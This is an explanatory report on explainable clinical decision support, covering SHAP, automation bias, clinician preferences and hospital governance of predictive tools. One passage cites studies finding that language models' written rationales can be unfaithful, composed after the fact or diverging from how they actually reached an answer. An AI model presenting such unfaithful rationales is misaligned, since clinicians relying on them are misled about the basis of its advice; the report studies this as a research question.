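# Explainable clinical decision support: trade-offs among clinicians, hospital managers, regulators and payers

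## What explainable clinical decision support is and who decides on it

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives a health professional information, predictions or recommendations about a particular patient. For example, it might warn that two drugs interact dangerously or estimate the chance that a patient leaving intensive care will have to return. Explainable CDS also shows the professional some of the basis for its advice, such as the measurements that most influenced a prediction. People also use the term CDS more broadly. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets out which of these tools it regulates as medical devices in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which cites a list that also includes order sets (ready-made bundles of tests and treatments for a condition), documentation templates and reference material.

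*An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020) traces computer-based CDS to the 1970s. The early programs were time-consuming, connected poorly with other hospital systems and were seldom used outside universities. They already raised the question of who would be at fault if a doctor followed advice that nobody could fully explain.

### Rules, learned models and language models

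In a rule-based tool, people write the logic themselves as IF-THEN statements. For example, if the patient takes a blood thinner and the doctor orders aspirin, then the tool shows a warning. Even very simple rules can matter. Sutton and colleagues describe one that limited routine blood panels in a children's heart intensive care unit to one every 24 hours. The projected saving was $717,538 a year, with no increase in deaths or length of stay.

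Developers build a machine-learning tool by fitting a model to the records of past patients whose outcomes they know, rather than by writing the rule themselves. The model links measurements to outcomes, and the software applies it to new patients. The model may combine so many numbers that no one can follow how it reaches a prediction. People call such a model opaque, or a black box.

Large language models are best treated as a separate kind of tool, because they take almost any question and generate an answer in sentences, which makes checking them very different from checking a risk score. *Uptake of Clinical Decision Support Systems Among Health Care Professionals*, a survey report from June 2026, still uses the older division between tools that run on written medical knowledge and tools that do not. Yuksel (2025), in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*,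 describes an assistant inside the record system of a European university hospital that answers questions using the patient's file, hospital documents and the medical literature. In five months, 1,028 users held 14,910 conversations with it, mostly to find information and get help with documents.

Much of that work is clerical and only borders on decision support, but physicians' use of AI is moving closer to clinical decisions. The American Medical Association (AMA) surveyed 1,692 physicians early in 2026 for its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026). Nearly 40% used AI to summarise research and standards of care, 26 percentage points more than in 2024. In November, *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reported on a newer survey in which many physicians used AI to make clinical decisions despite worries about its accuracy.

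### Kinds of explanation

An inherently interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow its calculation. The simplest example is a points score. A hypothetical score might give two points for a ventilator, one for an infection and one for a heart rate above 110, and recommend keeping anyone with three or more points in the unit. A clinician who doubts the result can redo the sum by hand. Linear models, which add up weighted inputs, and small decision trees are also inherently interpretable.

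A post-hoc explanation uses a second method, after the prediction, to describe what an opaque model did. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 31 studies that tested CDS explanations on people, and over 80% relied on post-hoc methods. One of these, Grad-CAM, lays a heatmap over a scan to mark the regions that most influenced a neural network's classification. Counterfactual explanations give a small change in the inputs that would have altered the output. *Explainable AI in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Abbas, Jeong and Lee, 2025) reviewed 62 studies and found that the most frequent method was SHAP, a form of feature attribution, which assigns each input a share of the prediction.

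SHAP is based on the Shapley value from game theory, which divides a joint result among the players who produced it. In an invented example, a model with only two inputs predicts how many more days a patient will stay in intensive care. The average prediction over all patients is 4.0 days. Including only the fact that this patient is on a ventilator raises the prediction to 6.4 days. Including only the fact that the patient's blood oxygen is good, at 97%, lowers it to 3.2. With both facts it is 6.0. The ventilator adds 2.4 days if it enters the calculation first (6.4 − 4.0) and 2.8 days if it enters second (6.0 − 3.2), so SHAP assigns it the mean, +2.6 days. Oxygen gets the mean of −0.8 and −0.4, which is −0.6. The average prediction and the two shares add up to the patient's prediction (4.0 + 2.6 − 0.6 = 6.0). With ten inputs there are more than 3.6 million possible orders, so software usually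 approximates the means.

The clinician sees only the result, ventilator +2.6 and oxygen −0.6, which is easy to misread. The +2.6 is the number of days that being on a ventilator added to the model's prediction. It is not an estimate of the ventilator's causal effect, so removing the ventilator would not shorten the patient's stay by 2.6 days.

This is a local explanation, an account of one prediction for one patient. A global explanation describes how a model behaves across many patients. For instance, it might rank the inputs by their average influence. Gambetti and colleagues note that age, laboratory values and vital signs are often the main predictors in models of intensive-care deaths, readmissions and surgical complications. A doctor at the bedside has more use for a local explanation. Somebody deciding whether to buy or approve the tool also needs a global one, because one patient's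 case doesn't show much about how the model will behave for others.

Language models complicate explainability because by default they supply a written rationale that reads like a colleague's reasoning. A rationale is faithful if it reflects how the model actually reached its answer, which is a separate question from whether the answer is correct. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) tested faithfulness in three leading commercial models by removing elements that a rationale had mentioned and checking whether the answer changed. It also reordered the answer options and planted hints to see whether the rationale mentioned their influence. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), which used 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, found that consistent answers, and even agreement on an answer, can hide reasoning that diverges or that a model composed after the fact. Until someone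 shows otherwise for a given model, it seems safest to treat its rationale as a post-hoc explanation.

### How tools and their users go wrong

Sensitivity is the share of patients with a condition whom the tool flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the tool does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition, and it can be low even when sensitivity and specificity are fairly high. Suppose 1,000 patients leave intensive care and 50 of them will need to return. A tool with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 40 of the 50, but it also flags 95 of the other 950, so its positive predictive value is 40 out of 135, or about 30%.

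Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough. Researchers first described it in aviation, but it can also be large in medicine. The October 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms next to suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The experimenters invented the suggestions and deliberately made 12 of the last 40 wrong, so the size of the drop does not carry over directly to a working hospital. Designers hope instead for appropriate reliance, in which clinicians follow the tool when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong.

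### Who decides

Clinicians decide most often, since they use or ignore the tool's output with each patient. Hospital managers decide earlier, when they buy and configure the tool. This can include setting the alert threshold, the predicted risk at which the tool alerts or recommends action. Regulators decide whether a company may sell the tool and on what conditions. Payers, the public or private bodies that pay for care (such as Medicare in the United States, a national health service or an insurer), decide whether to fund the tool or the care it leads to. Developers have already chosen the data, the model and the form of explanation by the time these groups decide. Patients are affected by decisions about the tool but make almost none of them.

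Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, sort the people concerned into five classes: users, developers, affected parties, deployers and regulators. A doctor is a user, a patient is an affected party, and their example of a deployer is a hospital manager who decides to install a diagnosis system. One person can belong to several classes. They used more than 100 publications to list what each class wants. Users, for instance, want a system they can work with and trust to the right degree. The worst outcome for a deployer is that staff reject a system that works. Regulators want to be able to tell who is accountable for a mistake. Most of the publications only asserted that explanations help with these wants, and few tested whether they do.

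Langer and colleagues also distinguish between helping people judge whether a system is fair, safe or lawful and making it more so. Explanations do the first much more often. A feature attribution may show a regulator that a model relies on patients' ethnicity, but the model remains just as unfair until a developer changes it.

The five classes leave out payers, which is a serious gap for health care. Langer and colleagues warn that their list draws mainly on computer science and may omit some groups. Sutton and colleagues suggest that payers may be more willing to support CDS if someone can show savings elsewhere in the health system.

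### A tool for intensive care

*The EU AI Act, Stakeholder Needs, and Explainable AI* (Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues, 2025) applies the five classes to a tool that a company is still developing with clinicians and academic partners. Two of the paper's five authors represent the company. The tool is for intensive care unit coordinators, who have to choose which patient can move to another ward when someone else needs the bed. Less experienced assistant doctors sometimes make this choice. For each patient, the tool predicts the remaining length of stay and the probabilities of death and readmission, but it does not propose whom to move.

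The predictions come from a deep neural network, a large and opaque machine-learning model that the developers train on patient data from 2017 to 2024. The data are time series (measurements repeated over hours and days) and include vital signs, such as heart rate and oxygen saturation, and indicators such as the need for ventilation or the presence of an infection.

The team adds a post-hoc explanation because nobody can read the reasons for a prediction from the neural network itself. They expect to retrain the model regularly and perhaps change its structure, so they looked for methods that would work with any neural network. Their example is a SHAP heatmap for a single patient, which lists the five most important inputs in descending order and plots them over roughly the last 15 hours. Red marks the times when an input's value lengthened the predicted stay, and green marks the times when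 it shortened the stay. The team worries most about a very sick patient for whom the tool wrongly predicts a short stay. Clinicians must then rely on their own expertise, because the heatmap shows how the model reached its prediction but doesn't establish that the prediction is correct.

The paper compares the five classes with the roles in the European Union's AI Act and treats the tool as high-risk under that Act. In the Act, a "provider" is the organisation that develops a system or puts it on the market, and a "deployer" is the organisation that uses it. In American usage, "provider" instead means a doctor or hospital.

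| Class in Langer and colleagues | Role in the AI Act | In the intensive-care project | What they want, according to Hummel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Provider | Machine-learning researchers and engineers | A model that performs well and does so reliably |
| Deployer | Deployer | Hospital management | Clinicians who accept the tool, and a tool that meets the law |
| User | Natural person | Clinicians | Explanations they can understand, ease of use, and appropriate reliance |
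| Affected party | Natural person | Patients | Decisions that are correct and fair |
| Regulator | AI Office, AI Board, competent authorities and others | Competent authorities | Compliance |

Some rows have better evidence than others. For the clinicians, the team held a workshop, conducted interviews and followed one clinician on rounds. The entries for management, patients and regulators come largely from the team's own mapping and project meetings. Payers are missing again, although every extra night in intensive care has to be paid for.

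The table and the gap in it reflect three aims: good risk assessment, efficiency and compliance. Clinicians and patients care most about risk assessment. They want a prediction that is right for the individual patient and a fair chance of noticing when it is wrong. Managers and payers also need efficiency, which here means freeing beds sooner and wasting less staff time. Compliance requires documentation, logs and trained people to oversee the system, and responsibility for it falls on the developer and the hospital as well as on the authority that checks them. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) makes the general point that the formal documentation regulators and auditors may require can conflict with users' desire for simplicity and managers' efforts to build trust.

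In the intensive care unit, a coordinator who studies five inputs over 15 hours for every patient may catch a bad prediction, but the next patient waits longer for a bed. The records that an inspector needs do little to help the coordinator or the waiting patient that night. It is also unclear whether predictions should err towards short or long stays. Predicting short stays frees beds but means some patients leave too early, while predicting long ones fills the unit with people who could have moved.

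## What clinicians want from explanations

Clinicians have to decide whether to act on a prediction, usually while other patients wait, so they tend to judge an explanation by how much it helps them decide. They want advice that makes sense given what they already know about the patient, arrives before they have decided, takes seconds to read and leaves them free to disagree.

In June 2025, delegates of the American Medical Association (AMA) adopted a policy calling for AI tools that are explainable and validated, according to the AMA's *Make sure health AI works for patients and physicians* (2025). The AMA counts a tool as explainable only if physicians and other qualified people can access, interpret and act on its explanations when choosing a patient's care. It also wants data on safety and efficacy. A year later, TechTarget reported, the delegates added that AI in clinical decision support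 should stay under physician oversight and should not replace physicians' decisions. Because the AMA has an interest in protecting its members' authority, these votes are weak evidence of what helps at the bedside. Interviews with clinicians who have a tool in front of them are better evidence.

### What hospital staff ask for

*Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems* (Van Dort, Engelsma and colleagues, 2026) reviews 16 studies of what hospital staff thought of CDS with explanations. Eight came from North America, seven from Europe and one from China. The tools predicted outcomes such as sepsis, delirium, malnutrition and complications after surgery. Participants in every study responded to at least a prototype, but only four studies covered tools already in use.

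Staff accepted tools that performed well, fitted their existing work and were built into the electronic record. They lost trust in tools that drew on records they knew to be unreliable. Much of what decided acceptance therefore had little to do with explanations. Van Dort and colleagues point out that many of these demands already appeared in a 2003 list of rules for good CDS. Explanations add a new difficulty because staff have to learn to read them and find the time to do so. A participant in a study from a children's intensive care unit described the "mental gymnastics" of interpreting the display at three in the morning.

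Staff wanted explanations mainly to check whether an output was believable, and they used them this way in nine of the 16 studies. Dietitians, for example, looked up the factors behind a malnutrition score when they doubted it, and kidney specialists in Germany went back to their own assessment when they could not follow the tool's rationale. In eight studies staff also wanted something to act on, such as a recommended next step or a list of inputs they could change. One participant said, "What you want are modifiable things," and gave a history of hypertension as an example of an input nobody can change.

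Clinicians reasonably want explanations to guide treatment, but feature attributions can't do this because they don't measure cause and effect. Van Dort and colleagues note that developers did not design most of these models and explanations for that purpose.

The studies agree fairly well on layout. Staff preferred a short summary with detail on demand, simple bar or line charts, colour to mark severity, and related inputs grouped and listed in order of their contribution. They wanted risk as a whole-number percentage. One cardiologist objected that 58.6% implied an accuracy that there might be no evidence for. Staff also wanted the patient's results beside the explanation but clearly separated from it. In a study of a tool that scored chest X-rays, physicians wrongly assumed that the vital signs and laboratory values on the same screen were used to calculate the score. Van Dort and colleagues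 call their design advice preliminary. They did not weight the studies by quality, and some of the studies mentioned explanations only in passing.

### Where clinicians and developers part

The fullest account of how clinicians' wishes differ from developers' is *Solving the explainable AI conundrum by bridging clinicians’ needs and developers’ goals* (Bienefeld, Boss and colleagues, 2023), a study from the neurological intensive care unit of University Hospital Zurich. It followed the design of a tool for patients with bleeding around the brain from a burst aneurysm. The tool estimates their risk, over the next 48 hours, of delayed cerebral ischaemia, in which part of the brain loses its blood supply.

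Bienefeld and colleagues report a total of 112 developers and clinicians. They add together 95 nurses and physicians who answered a survey, six people in a focus group and 11 interviews, so the total may count some people more than once. They list only four developers, so their evidence about developers is much weaker than their evidence about clinicians.

The clinicians were keen at first, rating their intention to use the tool at an average of 6.4 on a seven-point scale. Their disagreements with the developers emerged when they tried the prototype. The developers wanted clinicians to understand what the model was doing (model interpretability), and put a heatmap of SHAP values over time on the screen. The clinicians wanted clinical plausibility, meaning a result that made sense given the patient's condition and treatment. One senior physician dismissed the heatmap with "I am not a mathematician",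 and wanted to know what the team had done on the day the risk peaked, whether the patient had developed the complication, and whether mannitol, a drug that lowers pressure in the skull, would reduce the risk.

The developers also trusted the data, since the model had picked the factors that predicted best, whereas the clinicians trusted what they observed in the patient. The tool had no way to record that a patient could no longer move an arm, though such a finding can matter a great deal. A resident asked for a place to enter physical examination findings so that the tool could combine them with everything else.

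Developers hoped the model would find unknown patterns, but clinicians said they would trust it only if it relied on established evidence. When a high white blood cell count was listed among the reasons for a high risk, a resident wondered whether it was a random correlation. Another physician had the same doubt about creatinine, a measure of kidney function, but added that if the machine were right, they would have discovered a new biomarker.

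The clinicians had good reason to be cautious. The developers had trained the model on only 143 patients and started with 60 possible inputs, a combination that can easily produce chance correlations. Given one patient who developed the complication and one who did not, the model ranked the pair correctly about 75% of the time. But a clinician who accepts only predictions that already look plausible gains little from them. Bienefeld and colleagues cite a sepsis tool whose alerts had to be delayed until symptoms appeared because clinicians did not trust earlier ones. The delay removed some of the warning time the tool was meant to provide.

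Bienefeld and colleagues saw a danger in what-if questions, which might seem to tell the physician whether mannitol would help. A user could lower the creatinine on the screen, watch the risk score fall and conclude that the patient's actual risk would fall too. The model had learned only correlations, so it could not support that conclusion. The researchers recommend causal models for such questions. They also want designs that allow for unfamiliar patterns in research and, in urgent care, let staff check a result quickly against clinical standards.

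Later studies confirm how much plausibility matters but also show that it isn't enough. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units. Twelve of the 14 linked their trust in a tool to whether it agreed with their own reasoning. Six trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations, and participants were mostly untroubled when two methods explained the same correct alert differently. But when Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, showed heart specialists a rule based on just two laboratory values, ten of 15 thought it too simple to add much. One said AI didn't need to restate what they already knew.

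An explanation probably helps clinicians most when it identifies a familiar factor that they had overlooked or weighed differently. They distrust reasons they have never heard of, and reasons they already had in mind are of little use to them.

### Formats they can read

Haas and colleagues also present SHAP more favourably. They interviewed 12 cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist in Germany about a prototype that uses seven laboratory values to warn of decompensation, a sudden worsening of heart failure. Each participant saw the same prediction for the same patient explained by a SHAP bar chart, by a table of counterfactuals and by the two-value rule, which comes from a method called Anchors.

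Twelve of the 15 participants ranked SHAP first. They liked the bars and colours, which showed at a glance what mattered. The counterfactual table took longer to read, and six people misread its rows as measurements over time. Several valued it for thinking through treatment options, but it could also mislead. One cardiologist said that a sodium level of 155 would be incompatible with life, and warned that the table might prompt someone to give a transfusion just to raise the haemoglobin.

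Other clinicians have liked feature attributions too. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (2025), ten clinicians compared SHAP with two other methods on real COVID-19 cases and favoured SHAP for its simplicity. In *Clinicians' Voice*, Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2024) interviewed 11 Dutch clinicians from several specialties, and most found a SHAP chart quick and intuitive. Some were suspicious of its simplicity because they found it hard to believe that a complex decision could be explained by a few bars.

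Van Dort and colleagues, by contrast, report that participants in four of their studies struggled with SHAP plots or values. The way the values were displayed probably explains much of the difference. Clinicians in one of those studies complained that the plot had too many dots. The Zurich physician who dismissed the SHAP heatmap had just said that a bar chart of SHAP values for the patient's baseline risk made sense. The German cardiologists saw a bar chart of seven blood values that they interpret routinely, and an interviewer had told them how to read it. Even so, seven of the 15 were unsure at some point what they were looking at.

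The heatmap Hummel and colleagues propose for intensive care coordinators is closer to the one the Zurich physician rejected, but it does show change over time, which some of the cardiologists found missing from their bar chart. Eight of the 15 cardiologists wanted a combination of formats. One suggested showing the SHAP chart by default, with counterfactuals available with a click.

### Deciding once whether to trust

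Even a readable chart takes time to read, and primary care appointments in the United States last only about 20 minutes on average. For *Designing AI for Trust and Collaboration in Time-Constrained Medical Decisions*, Jacobs, He and colleagues (2021) worked with 14 clinicians who prescribe antidepressants, ten in a first round of sessions and eight in a second. The first prototype showed how likely an invented patient was to drop out of treatment, which entries in the medical record had contributed to that estimate, and which drugs might suit the patient.

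The participants rarely brought up trust. When asked, they said they would have no time to judge the tool's trustworthiness with a patient in the room. They expected to decide once whether it was trustworthy and then use it. They would base that decision on randomised trials, the backing of a medical society and colleagues' experience. One participant found the chart of contributing factors "a little random". The researchers therefore replaced it with a link to a page on how they had validated the model. They also added next steps for patients at high risk of dropping out, such as earlier follow-up visits and behavioural therapy.

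In the second round, some of the tool's output surprised participants. The tool gave a high dropout risk to a middle-aged woman who seemed fairly healthy, and it favoured nortriptyline, an older antidepressant that one clinician would not normally consider even as a third choice. Participants now wanted reasons, and most abandoned advice they could not reconcile with their own knowledge. Jacobs and colleagues conclude that a tool should show, on request, how and why its advice departs from the usual guidelines.

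Clinicians elsewhere also expect to decide whether to trust a device before they use it. Three of the eight who discussed trust with Röber and colleagues said it comes automatically once a device has passed testing and certification, much as doctors rely on laboratory equipment without knowing how it works. In *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation* (2025), an interview study about software that reads electrocardiograms (ECGs), most clinicians did not need to know how an algorithm reached its result as long as it was certain to be highly accurate.

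A trial can establish that a tool is accurate on average, but not whether it is wrong about a particular patient. Jacobs and colleagues accept that a one-off decision puts more responsibility on whoever works out beforehand when the system is likely to err. Explaining predictions only on request also has a weakness, because clinicians ask for reasons when a prediction surprises them and so are unlikely to catch an error that matches their own.

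A tool is also harder to overrule when clinicians cannot trace how it reached its result. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* (2026) points out that doctors using a points score, such as HEART for chest pain, can notice that a patient falls outside the score's assumptions and justify a different decision. For a model with several hundred inputs, they have only a post-hoc explanation, which does not show how the model combined those inputs.

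### Differences among clinicians

Researchers often report that junior staff need explanations more than senior staff do. Rahman and colleagues suggest that juniors can learn from an explanation, while seniors look at it mainly when the output differs from what they expected. The evidence for this is thin, since only two of their 14 participants mentioned experience as affecting the need for explanations, and the remark they quote comes from a senior nurse talking about junior staff. In Van Dort and colleagues' review, a clinician also recommended a tool for "younger colleagues", but other participants feared that novices would simply follow the screen. The mammogram experiment supports this fear, since the inexperienced readers did worst when the suggestion was wrong. Junior staff may therefore need explanations most, but they could also be the least able to spot a bad one.

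Rahman and colleagues also conclude that clinicians need explanations less as they get used to a tool. This is a prediction, because none of their participants had worked with AI-driven CDS.

Nurses and doctors can want different amounts of detail. In *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians*, Jung, Zerlik and colleagues (2026) tested a two-screen design for a tool that recommends ventilator settings. The main screen showed the tool's level of certainty and warned of unusual input values. The second gave more detail on request, including which inputs had been available and which had mattered most. Four physicians and four nurses at a German university hospital all liked the main screen. For the list of inputs, the physicians chose the fullest version, with every value and the time of its measurement. The nurses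 chose the shortest and doubted that they would use the second screen at work. However, the physicians had taken part in earlier stages of the project and the nurses had not, so familiarity may explain some of the difference.

The same physicians rejected an if-then rule that approximated the tool's reasoning because they feared it would give a false sense of security. Perfusionists, who run the heart-lung machine during cardiac surgery, were more receptive to if-then logic. In *Human-Centered design requirements for clinical decision support in cardiac surgery perfusion* (2026), they preferred a decision tree to a probability chart or a counterfactual, and wanted recommendations to be optional and unobtrusive. Concerns also varied by job in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support* (2026), a study of HIV care in which prescribers spoke more about authority and liability,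 while support staff and care coordinators spoke more about workflow.

What clinicians want from an explanation also depends on urgency. A senior physician in Zurich needed to see within minutes whether a high score made sense and warranted an emergency scan. Clinicians in the ECG study said that emergencies leave no time to reason about a computer's output, and one wanted "to know less". In planned care, an explanation can become part of the consultation. The antidepressant prescribers wanted to go through drugs and side effects on the screen with the patient, and to add the patient's concerns so that the recommendations would change.

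Although urgent-care staff are short of time, *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care* (2025) reports that they valued predictions when the clinical picture was unclear and when an alert came with a specific intervention. A nurse in Rahman and colleagues' study thought that assigning a patient to a bed needs less explanation than diagnosing pneumonia. That may be true of an ordinary bed, but assigning an intensive-care bed may need as much explanation as a diagnosis, because freeing one can mean moving another patient out too early.

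### Stated preferences and actual use

Nearly all of this evidence records what clinicians say they prefer. Most of the interview studies involved eight to 15 people, often contacts of the researchers or volunteers interested in AI, who reacted to a prototype and a prepared case. One of the two interviewers in Haas and colleagues' study had helped develop the prototype, which may have softened the criticism.

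*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* describes a larger survey by Diprose and colleagues, in which 88% of 170 physicians preferred explainable AI, but the researchers did not ask how much accuracy the physicians would give up for it. Most clinicians in the ECG study assumed high accuracy and did without explanations. Neither result shows what clinicians would choose if the explainable tool missed a few more cases.

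Clinicians' opinions can also change once they use a tool. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025) asked clinicians whether they would be comfortable using machine learning in their own practice to estimate gestational age from scans. Their average agreement fell from 4.3 out of 5 before the study to 3.5 afterward. Extra time does not obviously explain the drop, since they took 19.6 seconds per image with explanations and 17.2 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

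Clinicians may like an explanation without making better decisions with it, and only experiments can measure whether their decisions improve. In interviews, doctors will favor a chart that is easy to read and agrees with their first impression, even if they and the model are both wrong.

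## What hospital managers want from the tool

Hospital managers buy a tool for hundreds of staff and thousands of patients, and they have to justify the expense. They first need staff to use it, since the hospital pays the same whether they do or not. They also want it to free beds or staff time, work with the hospital's record system, and need no more checking than the hospital can afford. A tool that harms patients can also expose the hospital to complaints, inspections and lawsuits. Managers value explanations mostly as a way to win over clinicians and catch problems early.

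Most US hospitals already have such tools. Richwine, Everson and Nong estimated from a 2025 survey of 2,203 hospitals that 69% used predictive AI and 54% used some form of AI for clinical decision support (*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, 2026). ASTP/ONC, the federal office for health information technology, put predictive AI use at 71% of hospitals in 2024 (*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI*, 2025). The two surveys worded the question and treated "don't know" answers differently, so the lower 2025 figure is not evidence of a decline.

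A hospital's record system strongly influences which predictive models it uses. Richwine and colleagues found that hospitals with Epic, the market-leading system, were 21 percentage points more likely to use predictive AI than similar hospitals with other systems. Among hospitals with predictive AI, 74% had models from the company that supplied their record system. These models already appear on the screens staff use, whereas someone has to connect an outside model. Hartford HealthCare, a network of seven hospitals in Connecticut, built its own tool to predict discharges, deaths and transfers to intensive care. *Patient Outcome Predictions Improve Operations at a Large Hospital Network* (Na, Villalobos Carballo and colleagues, 2023) reports that the tool received data from the commercial record system only once a day, at 8 a.m. The data dated from midnight, so the morning's predictions missed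 anything recorded after that.

### Choosing a tool and testing it

Either senior executives or the head of a single department may make the final purchase (Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy, 2024). *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026) recommends having two teams. A deployment team, which includes someone who knows the clinical work and someone who knows the software, writes down the tool's purpose, its known risks, the local test results and a plan for monitoring it. A separate governance team reviews the plan and can ask for changes. Bryan Health, a hospital group described in the paper, first decides whether a proposal needs a full review. If it does, five groups covering clinical care, IT and security, law, quality, and data analysis each apply a 12-question assessment.

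At this stage, an explanation gives the clinicians on a committee something specific to question. A list of the main inputs might show, for example, that a model depends on a blood test the hospital rarely orders. But a vendor can choose flattering cases for a demonstration. The hospital may also have to ask for more information than the law requires the vendor to disclose.

Local validation means running the model on data from the hospital's own past or current patients and comparing its predictions with what happened to them. *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* (Liao, Adelaine and colleagues, 2022) describes how UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's hospital system, does this even for models it buys. Its committee considers sensitivity, positive predictive value, the number of alarms, fairness, cost-effectiveness, and how many patients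 staff must examine to find one true case. It also oversees tools that predict length of stay or manage beds, because these affect care too. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *AI Governance* calls the hospital's position a "flipped responsibility", because the buyer has to do validation that one might expect of the vendor or regulator.

Many hospitals do only part of this work. In the 2024 survey, 82% of hospitals with predictive AI had tested at least a few of their models for accuracy on local data, and 74% had tested at least a few for bias, such as more false alarms for one ethnic group than another. Fewer had tested most or all of their models. The table gives ASTP/ONC's figures for this smaller group, and the split by hospital type appears to use the same measure.

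| 2024 | All hospitals | Members of hospital groups | Independent hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used predictive AI | 71% | 86% | 37% |
| Of those, tested most or all models for accuracy | 71% | 76% | 41% |
| Of those, tested most or all models for bias | 57% | 62% | 31% |
| Of those, monitored most or all models after launch | 58% | 62% | 38% |

One person answered for each hospital. Of these respondents, 15% did not know whether their hospital had tested for accuracy, and 21% did not know whether it had tested for bias. A "test" could be anything from a careful study to a quick comparison, so the figures probably show the gap between types of hospital better than the quality of testing at any of them.

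Managers may also do too little testing of tools they consider administrative. The 2023 survey found that hospitals were more likely to evaluate models locally if they used them to predict risks for inpatients than if they used them for billing or outpatient follow-up. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, the researchers suspected that hospitals wrongly thought administrative uses were less risky. A tool for managing beds could easily get as little testing, even though a wrong prediction can lead staff to send a sick patient home.

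Global explanations can help with local validation. When Hartford's developers compared their models for predicting deaths, the patient's current department was a crucial input at the largest hospital but was not among the top 30 at a small one. Doctors suggested this was because the small hospital had few departments and no intensive care. A manager could reasonably conclude that a model built for one site needs fresh testing at another. This work takes analysts' and doctors' time, and someone also has to check the explanations themselves.

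Testing the model alone can still mislead a buyer. Roller, Budde and colleagues (2022), in *When Performance is not Enough*, tested a tool at the Charité hospital in Berlin that predicts serious infections in kidney transplant patients. Eight doctors estimated the risk for 120 patients, half the time with a dashboard that showed the model's risk score and most important inputs. Given one patient who developed an infection and one who did not, the model assigned the higher risk to the infected patient about 72% of the time. The doctors did so 63% of the time without the dashboard and 62% with it. The experiment was small, but a hospital could buy an accurate model with explanations and find that it doesn't improve decisions.

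### Running the tool and withdrawing it

After buying a tool, a hospital has to decide where predictions appear and set the alert threshold. At Hartford, staff see a table of patients with a green alert for a likely discharge and a red one for a high or rapidly changing risk of death. Clicking on a probability opens a SHAP chart. This layout saves space and takes no time from busy staff, but they may not open the charts.

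Na and colleagues also report that the green alert at first required a predicted probability of at least 50%. At the largest hospital, about 70% of these alerts were correct, and they identified 60% of discharges. After three months the medical team asked for more alerts and accepted more mistakes, so the developers lowered the threshold to 40% for discharge within 48 hours and 25% for discharge within 24 hours. About 62% of alerts were then correct, and they identified 75% of discharges. The medical team, like managers, wanted the tool to find more patients who could leave.

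Training has to cover the explanation as well as the prediction. SHAP charts confused the German cardiologists even after an interviewer had explained them, so a short email probably won't be enough. A one-hour class for 200 users would take 200 hours of staff time, and the hospital would have to repeat it for new staff. Joyce and colleagues advise updating the training when new risks emerge and retraining people who use a tool inappropriately.

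Monitoring starts with knowing which tools the hospital has. Joyce and colleagues recommend a searchable inventory that names the person accountable for each one. The inventory also helps the hospital answer outside requests. In 2022, California's attorney general began writing to hospital chief executives to ask for lists of the commercial decision tools they were using. Someone then has to track errors and performance drift, which is a gradual loss of accuracy as patients, treatments or data change. The hospital also has to decide in advance how bad the results must get before it pauses the tool.

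Patients are unlikely to report an AI error because they seldom know that staff are using AI. Duke Health therefore added an AI flag to its ordinary form for reporting safety incidents. When someone ticks it, a clinical reviewer and a member of the AI governance team join the investigation. An explanation saved with the prediction could help them work out which inputs led to the error. It could also show a court what the clinician had seen, which might help or hurt the hospital.

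Retraining a model can also change its explanations. A doctor who has learned which inputs usually affect the score most may find different ones at the top of the list after an update. The hospital would then need to test the new explanations and tell staff about them, as well as repeat the accuracy checks.

Regular monitoring can catch serious failures. *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment* (Wang and Wang, 2026) describes a UW Health tool that drafts clinical notes from recorded conversations. After a template change, the accuracy of diagnosis coding in the notes fell from 79% to 35%. Staff noticed this through routine monitoring, redesigned the template and ran extra training. *Health systems stood up AI governance for launch* (Digital Health Insights, 2026) reports that almost all hospitals now have committees for approving new tools, but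 that they are much less able to say who checks a tool 18 months later.

Withdrawing a tool also takes work. Joyce and colleagues want a substitute workflow ready before launch, so that care can continue if the hospital switches the tool off. Wang and Wang found only one detailed account of a hospital permanently withdrawing an AI tool for its operations. The hospital, a government hospital in Southeast Asia, launched an information chatbot in December 2023 and ended it in February 2025, after finding that few people used it and that it overlapped with other systems. Explanations don't make withdrawal much easier, although staff may keep what they learned from them. Hartford's doctors had paid little attention to red cell distribution width, a measure of variation in the size of red blood cells, until it appeared as a major input in the model for predicting deaths. After checking published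 studies, they agreed to consider it in their own assessments.

### What checking and upkeep cost

Published cost data are scarce. Wang and Wang cite a review of 117 economic evaluations of medical AI, of which only 28% reported implementation costs and 57% reported operating costs. *Paying for clinical AI* (2026) argues that, besides the vendor's bill, hospitals should count engineering, validation, monitoring, oversight and any patient data they give the vendor in return.

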